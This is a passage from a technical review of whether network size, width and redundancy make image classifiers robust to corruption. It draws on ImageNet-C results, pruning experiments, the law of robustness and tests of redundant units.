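| DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-161 | 25.6 → 22.9 | 73.4 → 66.4 | 92.8 → 84.6 | 40.3 → 36.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 to ResNeXt-101 | 22.9 → 21.0 | 68.2 → 62.2 | 88.6 → 80.1 | 38.6 → 35.0 |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 30.2 → 23.9 | 84.7 → 76.7 | 103.9 → 105.0 | 45.6 → 45.8 |
| ResNet-50 to ResNeXt-50 | 23.9 → 22.9 | 76.7 → 68.2 | 105.0 → 88.6 | 45.8 → 38.6 |

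In two of the four families, DenseNet and ResNeXt, the larger network improves on both mCE and relative mCE. About half of DenseNet's 7-point drop in mCE comes from fewer errors on clean images and half from losing less accuracy under corruption, and the split is similar for ResNeXt. The larger ResNet and VGG networks improve on mCE only because they are more accurate on clean images. Going from 11 to 19 layers in VGG, for example, lowers mCE from 93.5 to 88.9 but leaves relative mCE at about 123.

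Changing the network's design reduced the error added by corruption more than enlarging the network did. ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 both have about 25 million parameters, but switching from ResNet-50 to ResNeXt-50 lowers that added error by 7.2 points, twice as much as either of the successful enlargements. DenseNet-121 has only about 8 million parameters and makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images, but it has lower mCE and relative mCE.

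These comparisons don't isolate width, because DenseNet-161 is both deeper and wider than DenseNet-121, and ResNeXt-101 has twice as many layers as ResNeXt-50. Parameter count can also be misleading. Dividing a convolution into groups reduces the number of weights, which allows ResNeXt-50's grouped layers to have twice as many channels as the corresponding layers of ResNet-50. ResNeXt-50's advantage could therefore come from width, grouping or both.

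Hendrycks and Dietterich's results also include pairs of networks with similar clean accuracy but very different sizes, and the larger network is more robust in some of these pairs but not in others. SqueezeNet, with about 1.2 million parameters, makes slightly fewer clean errors than AlexNet, with about 61 million (41.8% against 43.5%). But SqueezeNet's mCE is worse, at 104.4, and JPEG compression alone accounts for nearly half of the gap. CondenseNet, a slimmed-down DenseNet with about 5 million parameters, has a clean error of 26.3% and an mCE of 80.8, compared with 25.8% and 81.6 for VGG-19 with batch normalisation, which has about 144 million parameters. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe this CondenseNet as slightly less robust than larger models of similar accuracy, which is true of DenseNet-121 but not of this VGG.

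The evidence on stability is more consistent. On ImageNet-P, the larger versions of DenseNet, ResNeXt and ResNet changed their answers less often than the smaller ones. As a percentage of AlexNet's, the average rate of change fell from 56.4 to 46.9 for DenseNet, from 52.4 to 43.2 for ResNeXt and from 72.8 to 58.0 for ResNet. But the larger networks are also more accurate on clean pictures, and the comparison doesn't separate stability from accuracy.

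### Surveys of many networks

A statistical way to separate size from clean accuracy is a partial correlation. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that alters pictures in gradually increasing strength, found that larger versions of the transformer DeiT3 lost less accuracy. Its analysis then removed the effect of clean accuracy and concluded that better clean accuracy explains the improvement and the number of parameters does not. With s for size, a for clean accuracy and c for accuracy on altered pictures, the partial correlation is

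$$r_{sc\cdot a}=\frac{r_{sc}-r_{sa}\,r_{ca}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sa}^2)(1-r_{ca}^2)}}$$

where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of the three.

The method is fragile when size and clean accuracy rise together, as they usually do within a family of networks. Suppose size correlates at 0.90 with clean accuracy, and clean accuracy correlates at 0.95 with accuracy on altered pictures. If size correlates at 0.85 with accuracy on altered pictures, the partial correlation between them, controlling for clean accuracy, is −0.04. If size correlates at 0.90 instead, the partial correlation is 0.33. A handful of models is too few to distinguish 0.85 from 0.90. A partial correlation near zero counts against the idea that surplus parameters give a separate kind of protection, but size may still help by improving clean accuracy.

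Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, avoided the common problem of differences in training by using 6,466 small networks that had all been trained in the same way. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C varied widely, and a design that ranked high on one corruption often ranked low on another. Even so, a search based only on clean accuracy found networks that averaged 56.9% over all the corruptions, compared with 58.6% for the best of the 6,466. Under adversarial perturbations, average accuracy ranged from 21% to 40% among 408 designs with identical parameter counts. The connections between layers clearly matter a great deal for adversarial robustness, but accuracy under noise or blur need not vary as much.

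*Robust Onion* reports that larger detectors keep more of their accuracy, but two of its image networks, with 303 million and 195 million parameters, were about equally robust. Both have 24 blocks of layers, so depth may explain the trend better than parameter count. The two networks also differ in design and pretraining, so this comparison is only weak evidence that depth matters more.

Someone who can't afford to train large networks can look for published pairs that differ only in width, the number of channels per layer. *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (2026), which studies whether clean accuracy, parameter count or design explains a network's tolerance to shrunken pictures, uses 20 ImageNet networks with 3.5 to 88.6 million parameters. Two of these, ConvNeXt-Small and ConvNeXt-Base, have the same number of layers but different widths, with small differences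 in training settings. ConvNeXt-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Small have the same widths but different depths. Testing all three on the same corrupted pictures would roughly separate the effects of width and depth.

### Removing weights from a trained network

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. If surplus capacity protects against corruption, a pruned network should lose accuracy on corrupted pictures before it loses much on clean ones.

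Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found this for noise. They pruned a ResNet-50 using gradual magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights in steps during training. The table gives the network's percentage accuracy on ImageNet and on four ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Weights removed | Clean | Brightness | Defocus blur | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise |
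|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 69.5 | 49.8 | 45.4 | 42.2 |
| 70% | 75.0 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 42.0 | 37.9 |
| 90% | 72.6 | 64.1 | 44.7 | 32.9 | 25.3 |

Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by 4.1 points on clean pictures and by 12.6 to 16.9 points on the three types of noise. On the nine other corruptions in the results, accuracy fell by 4.0 to 6.0 points, little more than on clean pictures. (The paper's table shows the largest relative loss, 40%, for impulse noise, although its text attributes it to shot noise.) The extra harm was therefore mostly limited to noise, and it is an overstatement to say that pruning makes networks less robust to corruption in general.

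Hooker and colleagues also looked for the pictures that pruning affects most. They trained 30 networks at each pruning level and selected the pictures for which those networks' most common answer differed from that of 30 unpruned networks. At 90% pruning, these pictures made up 10% of the test set. Volunteers who examined a sample judged that 44% of the affected pictures required fine distinctions between similar classes, compared with 9% of the others. Visible faults such as blur were about equally common in both groups. Hooker and colleagues suggest that much of the excess capacity stores features useful for unusual pictures. That would be a benefit of size rather than redundancy, because those weights would carry information that the rest of the network lacks.

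In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) pruned trained networks, retrained them on the full original schedule and repeated the cycle. They defined a network's prune potential as the largest share of weights it can lose while its error stays within 0.5 percentage points of the original's. For a small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the prune potential was 85% on clean images and averaged 67% over corruptions at severity 3. Under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, it was almost zero.

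A prune potential of zero sounds worse than it is, because an extra error of just over 0.5 points is enough to cause it. Their second measure shows the size of the harm. With E for error on clean pictures and E′ for error on corrupted ones, it is

$$(E'_{\text{pruned}}-E_{\text{pruned}})-(E'_{\text{full}}-E_{\text{full}})$$

The pruned network loses more under corruption than the full one. Averaged over all corruptions, the difference reached about 2 points when pruning removed single weights and 3 points when it removed whole filters.

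Diffenderfer and colleagues suspected that the choice of pruning method caused such losses. They compared six methods on five network designs, removing 50% to 95% of the weights and running each combination five times. The last column compares the pruned networks with unpruned ones on CIFAR-10-C.

| Method | When it removes weights | What happens to the remaining weights | Accuracy under corruption |
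|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | once, after training | they train a little longer | lower |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | in steps during training | they continue training | lower |
| Weight rewinding | after each of several full training runs | they return to early values and train again | moderately higher |
| Learning-rate rewinding | after each of several full training runs | they keep their values and repeat the schedule | moderately higher |
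| Edge-popup | before any weight has trained | they keep their random starting values | clearly higher |
| Biprop | before any weight has trained | they reduce to two possible values | clearly higher |

The last four build on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network already contains a small one that can do the same task. Edge-popup and biprop search for this small network directly, using the training pictures only to choose which random weights to keep. These networks sometimes had slightly lower clean accuracy than the unpruned ones, so their gains under corruption didn't come from better classification in general.

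The gains from learning-rate rewinding may come partly from longer training. Diffenderfer and colleagues removed 20% of the remaining weights in each cycle, so removing 95% of the weights takes 13 or 14 cycles and roughly 14 times as many training steps as the unpruned network received. An unpruned network that repeats the same schedule 14 times would be a fairer baseline. This objection applies less to weight rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to their early values before the last run.

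The pruning method doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Liebenwein and colleagues' procedure repeats the original learning-rate schedule after each cut, which amounts to learning-rate rewinding, and they still found that pruning did harm. Diffenderfer and colleagues reply that the starting network must be large enough. ResNet-20 has about 0.3 million parameters, while the ResNet-18 in their tests has about 11 million. Liebenwein and colleagues' figures partly support this. Their wide network, WRN16-8, could lose 98% of its weights when tested on clean pictures and 96% when tested on corrupted ones. But for VGG16, which is larger, the share it could lose fell from 98% to 81%, so starting size can't be the only factor.

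If a large network can lose most of its weights and remain as robust, it may need the extra weights only during training. Kumar suggests this to explain why the digit networks tolerated pruning even though the wider ones had an advantage. Liebenwein and colleagues propose that training a network with many parameters tends by itself to produce solutions that generalise better, and that suitable training images can partly replace this effect. When they included nine corruption types in the training of ResNet-20, it could lose about 85% of its weights without losing accuracy on that mixture. It could still lose far fewer before its accuracy fell on some corruption types left out of training. All four of ImageNet-C's corruption groups were present in both training and testing, so entirely new corruptions might have done more harm.

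A direct test would compare the pruned network with one trained from the start with the same number of weights as the pruned network has left. If the pruned network is more robust, its larger starting size made the difference. Diffenderfer and colleagues came close to this test with a WideResNet-18 that had 96% of its weights removed. It scored 91.2% on CIFAR-10-C, over 2 points more than an unpruned ResNeXt-29 trained with the same data augmentation. The two networks have different architectures, so the gain may not come from size.

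These experiments also provide less evidence about width than they seem to, because removing individual weights makes a network sparser but can leave every unit in place. After Kumar removed 95% of the weights from three of the digit networks, every hidden unit was still active. Such a pruned network may be as wide as before, with as many units that could carry overlapping information, so its robustness isn't evidence against redundancy between units.

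Filter pruning, unlike removing single weights, makes a network narrower, and Liebenwein and colleagues found that it did more harm under corruption. WRN16-8 could lose 86% of its filter weights on clean pictures but only 76% on corrupted ones, a much larger drop than with single weights. This is some evidence that units matter after training too. However, they point out that removing whole filters is generally harder, so the result may reflect cruder pruning rather than the loss of useful overlap.

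### Robustness during training

The length of training can also distort a comparison between networks of different widths. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) followed a ResNet-18 through training and measured how similar its features were for clean and corrupted versions of the same images. In the early layers, the similarity was highest near the start of training and then declined, more steeply for more severe corruptions. The deeper layers showed no such trend.

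They then stopped updating the early layers early in training and kept training the rest of the network. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting the early layers to a previously saved state and then training them at a much lower rate raised it to 43.1%.

The title's claim that robustness "emerges" early has weaker support than the claim that training reduces it. In a test with ResNet-18, Yang and colleagues froze the early layers at different points between epoch 0 and epoch 40, and freezing them sooner worked slightly better. At epoch 0 the layers still had their random starting weights, so they had learned nothing. Training may reduce robustness because early layers learn to use fine detail, which noise easily destroys. Consistent with this, the frozen networks made fewer errors on middle- and high-frequency patterns.

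The fading affects features in the early layers, and the whole network's accuracy on corrupted pictures may still rise throughout training. But the fading can bias a comparison between wide and narrow networks. If a wide network reaches the target loss after 30 epochs and a narrow one after 60, the wide network's early layers have had half as long to deteriorate, so it might do better in noise even if its width gave no protection. If both train for the same number of epochs, the wide network may continue training long after it has fitted the pictures, which could hide a real advantage.

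Freezing the early layers during training can greatly change the measured benefit of a larger network. Yang and colleagues tested a Wide ResNet-50 and the much smaller MobileNetV2 on four corrupted versions of a 100-class ImageNet subset. Their accuracies on the clean images were 85.6% and 84.6%. With ordinary training, the average mCE was 88.0 for the wide network and 94.2 for the small one, a gap of 6.2 points. With frozen early layers, the scores were 77.2 and 92.6, a gap of 15.4 points. The two networks differ in design as well as size, so a cleaner experiment would use several widths of one design and freeze the early layers of each at the same epoch.

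## What theorems say about size and stability

Mathematicians can avoid the problem of training differences by working out what any network of a given size could achieve. They have proved that, under certain conditions, a small network can't both fit noisy training labels and respond smoothly to changes in its input. The proof doesn't guarantee that a large network will do both.

### The law of robustness

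The Lipschitz constant of a function is the greatest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. Suppose a network labels an image 9 if its score is positive and 4 if its score is negative. If the network's Lipschitz constant is 5 and an image scores 1, the image has to change by at least 1/5 = 0.2 before the label can flip. A low constant therefore guarantees a margin, as long as the scores aren't also tiny.

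Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on this constant. Take a network f with p parameters and n training pictures of d values each, with labels between −1 and 1. With high probability,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\tau^2-\epsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ C\,\frac{\epsilon}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

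Here τ² is the label noise, the squared error of the best possible prediction. The network's training error is at least ε below it, so the network must have memorised some of the noise. C stands for constants and logarithmic factors. The theory scales pictures to a length of about 1. If p is about n, the Lipschitz constant must be of order √d, which is 28 for a 784-pixel image of a digit. It can fall to order 1 only when p reaches nd.

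The law requires label noise because without it a small network could be both smooth and correct. For example, if one flat boundary separated all 4s from all 9s, 785 parameters would be enough. The law also requires the weights to be bounded. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that violates the law when that parameter can be extremely large.

The remaining condition is isoperimetry, which concerns how the pictures are distributed. For every function f with Lipschitz constant L, and every t,

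$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big)$$

where c is a constant of the distribution. In words, a smooth function of many variables has nearly the same value almost everywhere. Points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 are an example. In 784 dimensions, a point's height above the equator is typically only 1/√784, or 0.036.

The proof starts with a single function f, fixed before the data are drawn, and random labels of +1 or −1. To fit the labels, f must equal +1 on about half of the pictures and −1 on the rest. Isoperimetry keeps f close to its average, so f takes at least one of these values with probability below about exp(−d/L²). The chance that f fits all n pictures is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). With N functions to choose from, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times as large. For a family with p parameters of limited precision,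 log N is roughly proportional to p. A fit is therefore plausible only if p is at least about nd/L², which means that L is at least about √(nd/p).

The limit is close to the best possible. On idealised data, Bubeck and Sellke fit any labels smoothly with n(d + 1) parameters by giving each training picture its own bump, as high as its label and too narrow to reach the others. The resulting function is smooth and fits the training set perfectly, but it is useless as a classifier because it outputs zero for nearly every new picture.

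Real pictures may not satisfy isoperimetry in all their dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke hope that a smaller "effective" dimension can replace d, and they guess 15 to 150 for MNIST. The law would then require 1 to 10 million parameters for a smooth fit. They compare this range with experiments in which adversarially trained MNIST networks improved sharply at around 200,000 parameters and continued to improve up to 3 million, but they call the comparison highly speculative.

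The case for larger networks is much weaker without isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) concludes that a smooth fit may not need nd parameters on a general distribution. In *Does Order Matter*, More, Das and colleagues (2026) give the limit for arbitrary distributions as order n^(1/d). For MNIST, with 60,000 training images (n) and 784 pixels per image (d), n^(1/d) is about 1.01, so the limit hardly restricts anything.

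### Copied units don't count

Bubeck and Sellke also proved a version for networks in which most weights are zero. In this version, the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant depends on the number of nonzero weights, apart from a logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor, pruning 95% of the weights raises the limit about 4.5 times (√20). If pruning leaves a network's Lipschitz constant unchanged, the constant must already have been far above the full network's limit.

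*A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the restriction on weight size for networks with one hidden layer. With m hidden units, the lower limit is of order √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor. The proof covers ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit puts a kink in the network's output along the flat surface where its sum is zero.

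Shmalo also proved a stronger version in which the number of distinct kinks replaces m. The earlier 48-unit network, made by copying 24 units, has only 24 distinct kinks if they are ReLU units, so its limit is the same as the original's. Exact redundancy therefore does not lower the limit, and extra units do so only if they add new kinks.

### From smoothness to margins

The Lipschitz constant is hard to apply to classifiers. The predicted label jumps at the decision boundary, so it has no finite constant. The underlying score has one, but halving every score halves the constant without moving the boundary.

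von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore use class stability S(f), the average distance from a picture to the nearest point with a different label. They consider a family of classifiers whose best member has an error rate of at least ε on new pictures. If a member's training error is at least ε below that best rate, then with high probability

$$S(f)<\frac{3K}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{nd}}$$

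K is an unspecified constant, and p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the family, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. If a second term that doesn't depend on p is larger, it replaces the right-hand side. The bound sets an upper limit on the average margin. For a margin comparable to the distances between pictures, p must be of order nd, as in Bubeck and Sellke's law.

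This result applies to finite families. For continuous parameters, von Berg and colleagues give an upper bound on a different quantity, the average score gap divided by the score's Lipschitz constant. That quantity is never larger than class stability, so an upper bound on it isn't an upper bound on class stability. In practice the finite version is enough, because a 32-bit parameter can take only about four billion values.

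Kumar's task of telling 4s from 9s has 11,791 training pictures of 784 pixels each, so nd is 9.24 million. Going from 24 to 64 hidden units (18,865 to 50,305 parameters) raises √(p/nd) from 0.045 to 0.074, which lifts the ceiling by a factor of 1.63. Reaching p = nd would take about 11,760 hidden units, nearly one per training picture, or 150 if the effective dimension is only 10.

Kumar's scores cannot be predicted from the factor of 1.63. Both networks may have average margins far below their ceilings, in which case raising the ceiling need not change either margin. K is also unknown, so the ceilings could be too high to constrain the margins.

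The theorem may not apply to this task. It holds with 95% confidence for 11,791 pictures only if ε is above 0.05. Even the best network of that size would then have to misclassify at least 5% of new 4s and 9s, but a lower error rate isn't hard to achieve for this pair of digits.

### Measured margins

Von Berg and colleagues also measured how margins change with width. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, 128 to 2,048 units wide, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also tested convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and networks with step-function units on MNIST. They trained each network to 99% accuracy on its training set and used five random seeds.

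They estimated each test picture's margin by running several adversarial attacks at sizes up to 2.0 and recording the smallest change that altered the label. If every attack failed, they recorded 2.0. Class stability rose with width in most comparisons, but for the eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10 it levelled off, following the same trend as test accuracy.

The measured margins agree only loosely with the theory. The theoretical ceiling for the eight-layer CIFAR-10 networks rises more than fivefold between widths of 256 and 2,048, so it doesn't explain why the margins level off. Even the widest of these networks has less than a quarter of nd parameters, if d is the number of pixel values. Since accuracy and stability rose together, larger margins may just be another sign of a better classifier.

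Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only around 50%. Class stability does not depend on the true label, so about half of the margins in the average are for wrong answers, where a larger margin is no benefit.

The attack search also adds uncertainty, since a successful attack gives only an upper limit on the margin, and a smaller change might also have worked. If the attacks search less efficiently on wide networks, part of the measured increase in margin isn't real. Von Berg and colleagues call their estimates conservative because they recorded 2.0 whenever the search failed, mostly for the largest networks, but this doesn't correct for overestimates from successful attacks.

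Training length affected the result for the eight-layer MNIST networks, where stability at first fell as width increased. The narrow networks needed up to seven epochs to reach 99% accuracy, while the widest needed only two. Further training tends to increase margins even after a network classifies its training pictures correctly. When von Berg and colleagues trained every width for seven epochs, stability rose with width throughout.

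They also tried artificial Gaussian data with increasing variance. At high variance, stability fell in the widest networks, which they link to weaker isoperimetry. However, raising the variance of such data only multiplies every distance by the same number. The reversal more likely comes from how the networks trained on larger inputs, or from the cap of 2.0 on the search.

### Large networks that are not robust

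Whether size is enough for stability depends on the kind of model. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) studies two simplified networks and measures their sensitivity, which is the length of the image vector multiplied by the steepness of the output at that image.

In a random-features model, training changes only the output weights, and the hidden units keep their random starting weights. For many common activation functions, Bombari and colleagues proved that this model's sensitivity grows at least as fast as the sixth root of n, however many units it has. Their proof assumes high-dimensional pictures, with n well below d^1.5. The second model approximates a network whose weights barely change during training. If its activation function is even, giving the same output for z and −z, sensitivity falls in proportion to √(nd/p), up to a logarithm, so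 size is then sufficient for stability as well as necessary. With tanh, which isn't even, sensitivity on artificial data levelled off about ten times higher than with z².

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, studied how much small random perturbations change a network's output on average. This average is closer to what a Gaussian noise test measures than the worst case is. For networks whose weights barely move in training, they derived an upper bound on the change that rises with width, then falls and finally levels off. The measured change also rose and then fell in MNIST networks 16 to 16,384 units wide. In two-layer networks whose weights started much smaller and moved a lot in training, it fell steadily with width.

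The effect of depth depended on the starting weights. With He initialisation, a common choice for ReLU networks, deeper networks changed more under perturbation. With LeCun initialisation, which starts from smaller weights, they changed less, and each extra layer multiplies the bound by 0.71. But Zhu and colleagues note that the signal also weakens with each layer under LeCun initialisation. If the scores shrink in the same proportion as the changes in them, the predicted labels are no more stable.

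### Width under adversarial training

Adversarial training fits a network to images altered to fool it. Developers often use very wide networks for this, but Wu, Chen and colleagues found in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) that wider networks were less stable. They trained a 34-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with one, five or ten times the basic number of channels. The setting λ controls how strongly training penalises the harm done by adversarial changes.

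The table gives percentages of test pictures under attacks that shift each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 steps. "Stable" means the attack didn't change the classifier's label, whether or not that label was right.

| λ | Width | Correct when clean | Stable | Correct and stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1× | 76.3 | 69.3 | 47.8 |
| 6 | 5× | 84.4 | 68.3 | 54.5 |
| 6 | 10× | 84.9 | 67.3 | 54.2 |
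| 18 | 1× | 70.1 | 74.6 | 47.0 |
| 18 | 5× | 80.0 | 73.8 | 55.4 |
| 18 | 10× | 82.2 | 72.0 | 56.4 |

At λ = 6, the share of pictures on which the network is stable is 2 percentage points lower for the widest network than for the narrowest, but the share on which it is both stable and correct is 6 points higher. The narrowest network is stable on more pictures only because it is more often stable but wrong, on 21.5% of pictures compared with 13.1% for the widest. Among the pictures that each network classifies correctly when clean, the narrowest is stable on 63% and the widest on 64%.

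With a second training method, increasing the network's width reduced stability among correctly classified pictures from 62% to 59% at the standard setting. Wu and colleagues recommend a higher λ for wider networks, and their best result came from the widest network at λ = 18. Developers who tune λ on a small network and reuse it on a large one will therefore underestimate how well the large one can perform.

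Wu and colleagues derive an upper bound on how steep the loss can be near a picture, and this bound grows with the square root of the network's width. In their measurements, the steepness itself also generally rose with width, which the bound alone doesn't prove. These results are compatible with the law of robustness, which sets only a minimum steepness for networks that fit noisy labels, so a large network can be much steeper.

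### From margins to blur and occlusion

Corruption robustness is an average, while the Lipschitz constant is a function's steepest slope anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit its training labels and still have an extremely small average squared slope, so their law sets no useful minimum on average sensitivity. Class stability is also an average, but of the distance to the nearest boundary, so it still depends on the worst direction at each input.

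Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between training error, smoothness and robust accuracy on new pictures a "fantastic open problem". More and colleagues prove one part of it, showing that if a network fits noisy labels exactly, its worst-case squared error within a distance ρ is higher on new pictures than on the training set by at least τ² − L²ρ². This guaranteed gap is largest for the smoothest networks, because smoothness lowers the worst-case error on the training pictures but can't remove the noise from new labels.

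Von Berg and colleagues give a bound only for test pictures from the same distribution as the training pictures, which usually excludes blurred or partly covered ones. A change smaller than a picture's margin still can't alter its classification, and for Gaussian noise and a flat boundary, the margin determines the error rate. But blur and occlusion often change a picture by much more than its margin.

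Suppose a digit has 80 white pixels, each with a value of 1, and a margin of 2. Blacking out three white pixels moves the picture by √3, or about 1.7, so the label can't change. A 7 by 7 patch that blacks out 20 of them moves it by √20, or about 4.5, and may remove the stroke that distinguishes a 9 from a 4. Halving the brightness of the whole digit moves it by the same distance, but a ReLU network without biases gives the same label at any brightness, because dimming the picture scales all the network's outputs equally. The margin is the same in both cases, so a tester can't use it to predict which of the two changes will cause an error.

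## Testing whether redundant units keep representations stable

The theorems limit what a network of a given size can achieve, but they do not establish whether training gives a wide network redundant units. Researchers test this by removing units and measuring how much accuracy or information the network loses. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) reviews several such experiments and concludes that redundancy contributes to robustness. This conclusion needs separate evidence for noisy images, because exact copies of a unit all receive the same noise.

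### The subset test

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) trained a wide network, chose w units at random from its last hidden layer and set the layer's other activations to zero. They then measured the test error without retraining, and repeated this with 500 random subsets of each size. When w was above a critical size, the reduced network made about as many errors as a complete network trained with only w units in that layer.

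They then predicted the activations of the whole layer from those of the subset by linear regression:

$$\hat x^{(W)}=A\,x^{(w)}$$

Here x^(w) is the vector of the subset's activations, W is the number of units in the full layer, and A is the matrix that minimizes the squared prediction error. R², the share of variance the prediction explains, was close to 1 for subsets above the critical size.

Finally, they examined the residuals, the parts of the activations that the prediction missed. If no unit in the subset responded to the loop of a 9, the residuals of all the loop-detecting units outside the subset would rise and fall together, depending on whether the digit had a loop. Above the critical size, the correlation between residuals dropped almost to zero, so the subset was missing only small deviations specific to each unit. Doimo and colleagues call such a subset a clone. The last column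 of the table is the layer's width divided by the critical size.

| Task | Network | Units in the layer | Critical size | Clones in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even MNIST digit | fully connected | 512 | about 50 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-28 | 512 | about 100 | about 5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Wide-ResNet-28 | 1,024 | about 200 | about 5 |

Above the critical size, the test error falls towards a limit, which they took from the combined predictions of 20 of the widest networks:

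$$\text{error}(w)-\text{error}_\infty\ \propto\ w^{-1/2}$$

Quadrupling the number of units therefore halves the excess error. Averaging independent measurements reduces their random error at the same rate, so Doimo and colleagues think the units carry independent estimates of the same features. The exponent alone is weaker evidence than the residuals. Doimo and colleagues mention earlier work that found a rate of w^(−1) in networks trained without weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights towards zero.

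Clones appeared only when a network was trained with weight decay and reached zero training error. When Doimo and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network without weight decay, the residuals stayed correlated and the error no longer followed the w^(−1/2) rule. On ImageNet, even a ResNet-50 with 8,192 units in its last hidden layer misclassified about 8% of its training images, and half of those units couldn't reconstruct the rest. The DenseNets and ResNeXts that prompted Hendrycks and Dietterich's remark about redundancy have at most about 2,200 units in that layer, so they are unlikely to contain clones there, though they may be redundant in a weaker sense or in earlier layers.

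Kumar's digit networks may also be too narrow. If the critical size for telling 4s from 9s were 50 units, as it is for telling odd digits from even ones, a 64-unit layer would have room for only one clone. Telling 4s from 9s is easier, so its critical size is probably smaller. The subset test would take minutes on a network of this size.

R² gives more weight to units whose activations vary a lot, so a subset can score 0.99 and still miss a faint feature. If the network relies on that feature when noise has destroyed the others, the subset is a clone only on clean pictures.

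### Units a network can lose

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two properties that are often both called "redundant". A unit is prunable if removing it barely changes the network's output, and redundant if its activation is a linear combination of other units' activations in the same layer.

A unit can be prunable without being redundant, and the reverse is also possible. A unit that detects something unique but has outgoing weights of zero can be pruned even though it is not redundant. Conversely, suppose two identical units have outgoing weights of 5 and −4. Together they pass on one times their shared activation, but removing the second raises this to five times. A network can therefore fail a removal test even when its layer is full of copies, unless the output weights are refitted after the removal.

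Casper and colleagues counted prunable units as the number they could remove at random before a fifth of the test labels changed. To count redundant units, they worked out how many independent directions were needed to describe 95% of the variance in a layer, then subtracted that number from the layer's total units. They varied the width from a quarter of the standard size to four times the standard. In all but two comparisons, the counts more than doubled on average each time the width doubled. Among AlexNets that differed only in their starting weights, those with more prunable units tended to have fewer redundant ones.

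They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels. Networks of standard size or wider memorised at least 99% of the labels, and the number of redundant units again more than doubled each time the width doubled. A network trained this way can do no better than chance on new pictures, clean or noisy, so redundancy alone does not show that a representation is useful.

Weight decay made little difference to these counts. This seems to contradict Doimo and colleagues, but the two groups probably measured different things. A layer can have many units that are nearly predictable from the others without dividing into complete clones with uncorrelated residuals. Casper and colleagues also found that prunable units multiplied in ImageNet networks, where Doimo and colleagues found no clones.

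Other experiments also found that information is widely spread among units. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) reports that random subsets of a pretrained layer did nearly as well as the full layer on new tasks, and that it hardly mattered which units were chosen. Tasks with about 100 classes needed a larger share of the units than CIFAR-10, which has ten. In an MNIST classifier, *Shannon observables* (2025) found that redundancy generally increased during training while the network came to depend less on any single unit. "Robust" in that paper means that the network tolerates the loss of units, whereas image noise leaves all the units in place and changes their input.

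### Shared and private noise

Suppose k units all measure the same feature of a picture, and each measurement is off by a random amount. Part of the error is shared, the same for every unit, with variance s². The rest is private, independent from one unit to the next, with variance t². The average of the k measurements contains the whole shared error, but the private errors partly cancel:

$$\mathrm{Var}=s^2+\frac{t^2}{k}$$

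If s² and t² are both 1, a single unit has a variance of 2 and the average of 16 units has a variance of 1.06. Adding more units can't bring the variance below 1. If the true value is 2 and the network errs whenever the measured value is below zero, the flip-probability formula for Gaussian noise gives an error rate of 7.9% with one unit and 2.6% with 16. More units can't bring the error rate below 2.3%. If all the noise were private, with the same total variance of 2, 16 units would bring the error rate below one in a hundred million.

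For noise in a picture, the shared part depends on which pixels the units read. An ordinary classifier adds no noise of its own, so copies of a unit have no private part, and 16 copies are exactly as noisy as one. With k different first-layer units whose weight vectors have length 1 and an average overlap of ρ (the dot product between two of the vectors), the variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

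Averaging 16 units removes only 9% of the variance when their overlap is 0.9, compared with 94% when it is zero. For units in deeper layers, the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels can replace the weight vector, as long as the noise is weak.

The small deviations that Doimo and colleagues found are a different kind of noise. They are differences, left over from training, in how the units respond to clean pictures. Averaging them out makes the network more accurate on clean pictures, but these differences can't show whether the units also respond differently to pixel noise.

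### The same limit in populations of neurons

Neuroscientists have studied this problem for decades, because nearby neurons in the brain often share noise. The information that N neurons carry about a stimulus is, roughly, the squared size of the signal divided by the variance of the noise that remains after the best weighting. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, write it as

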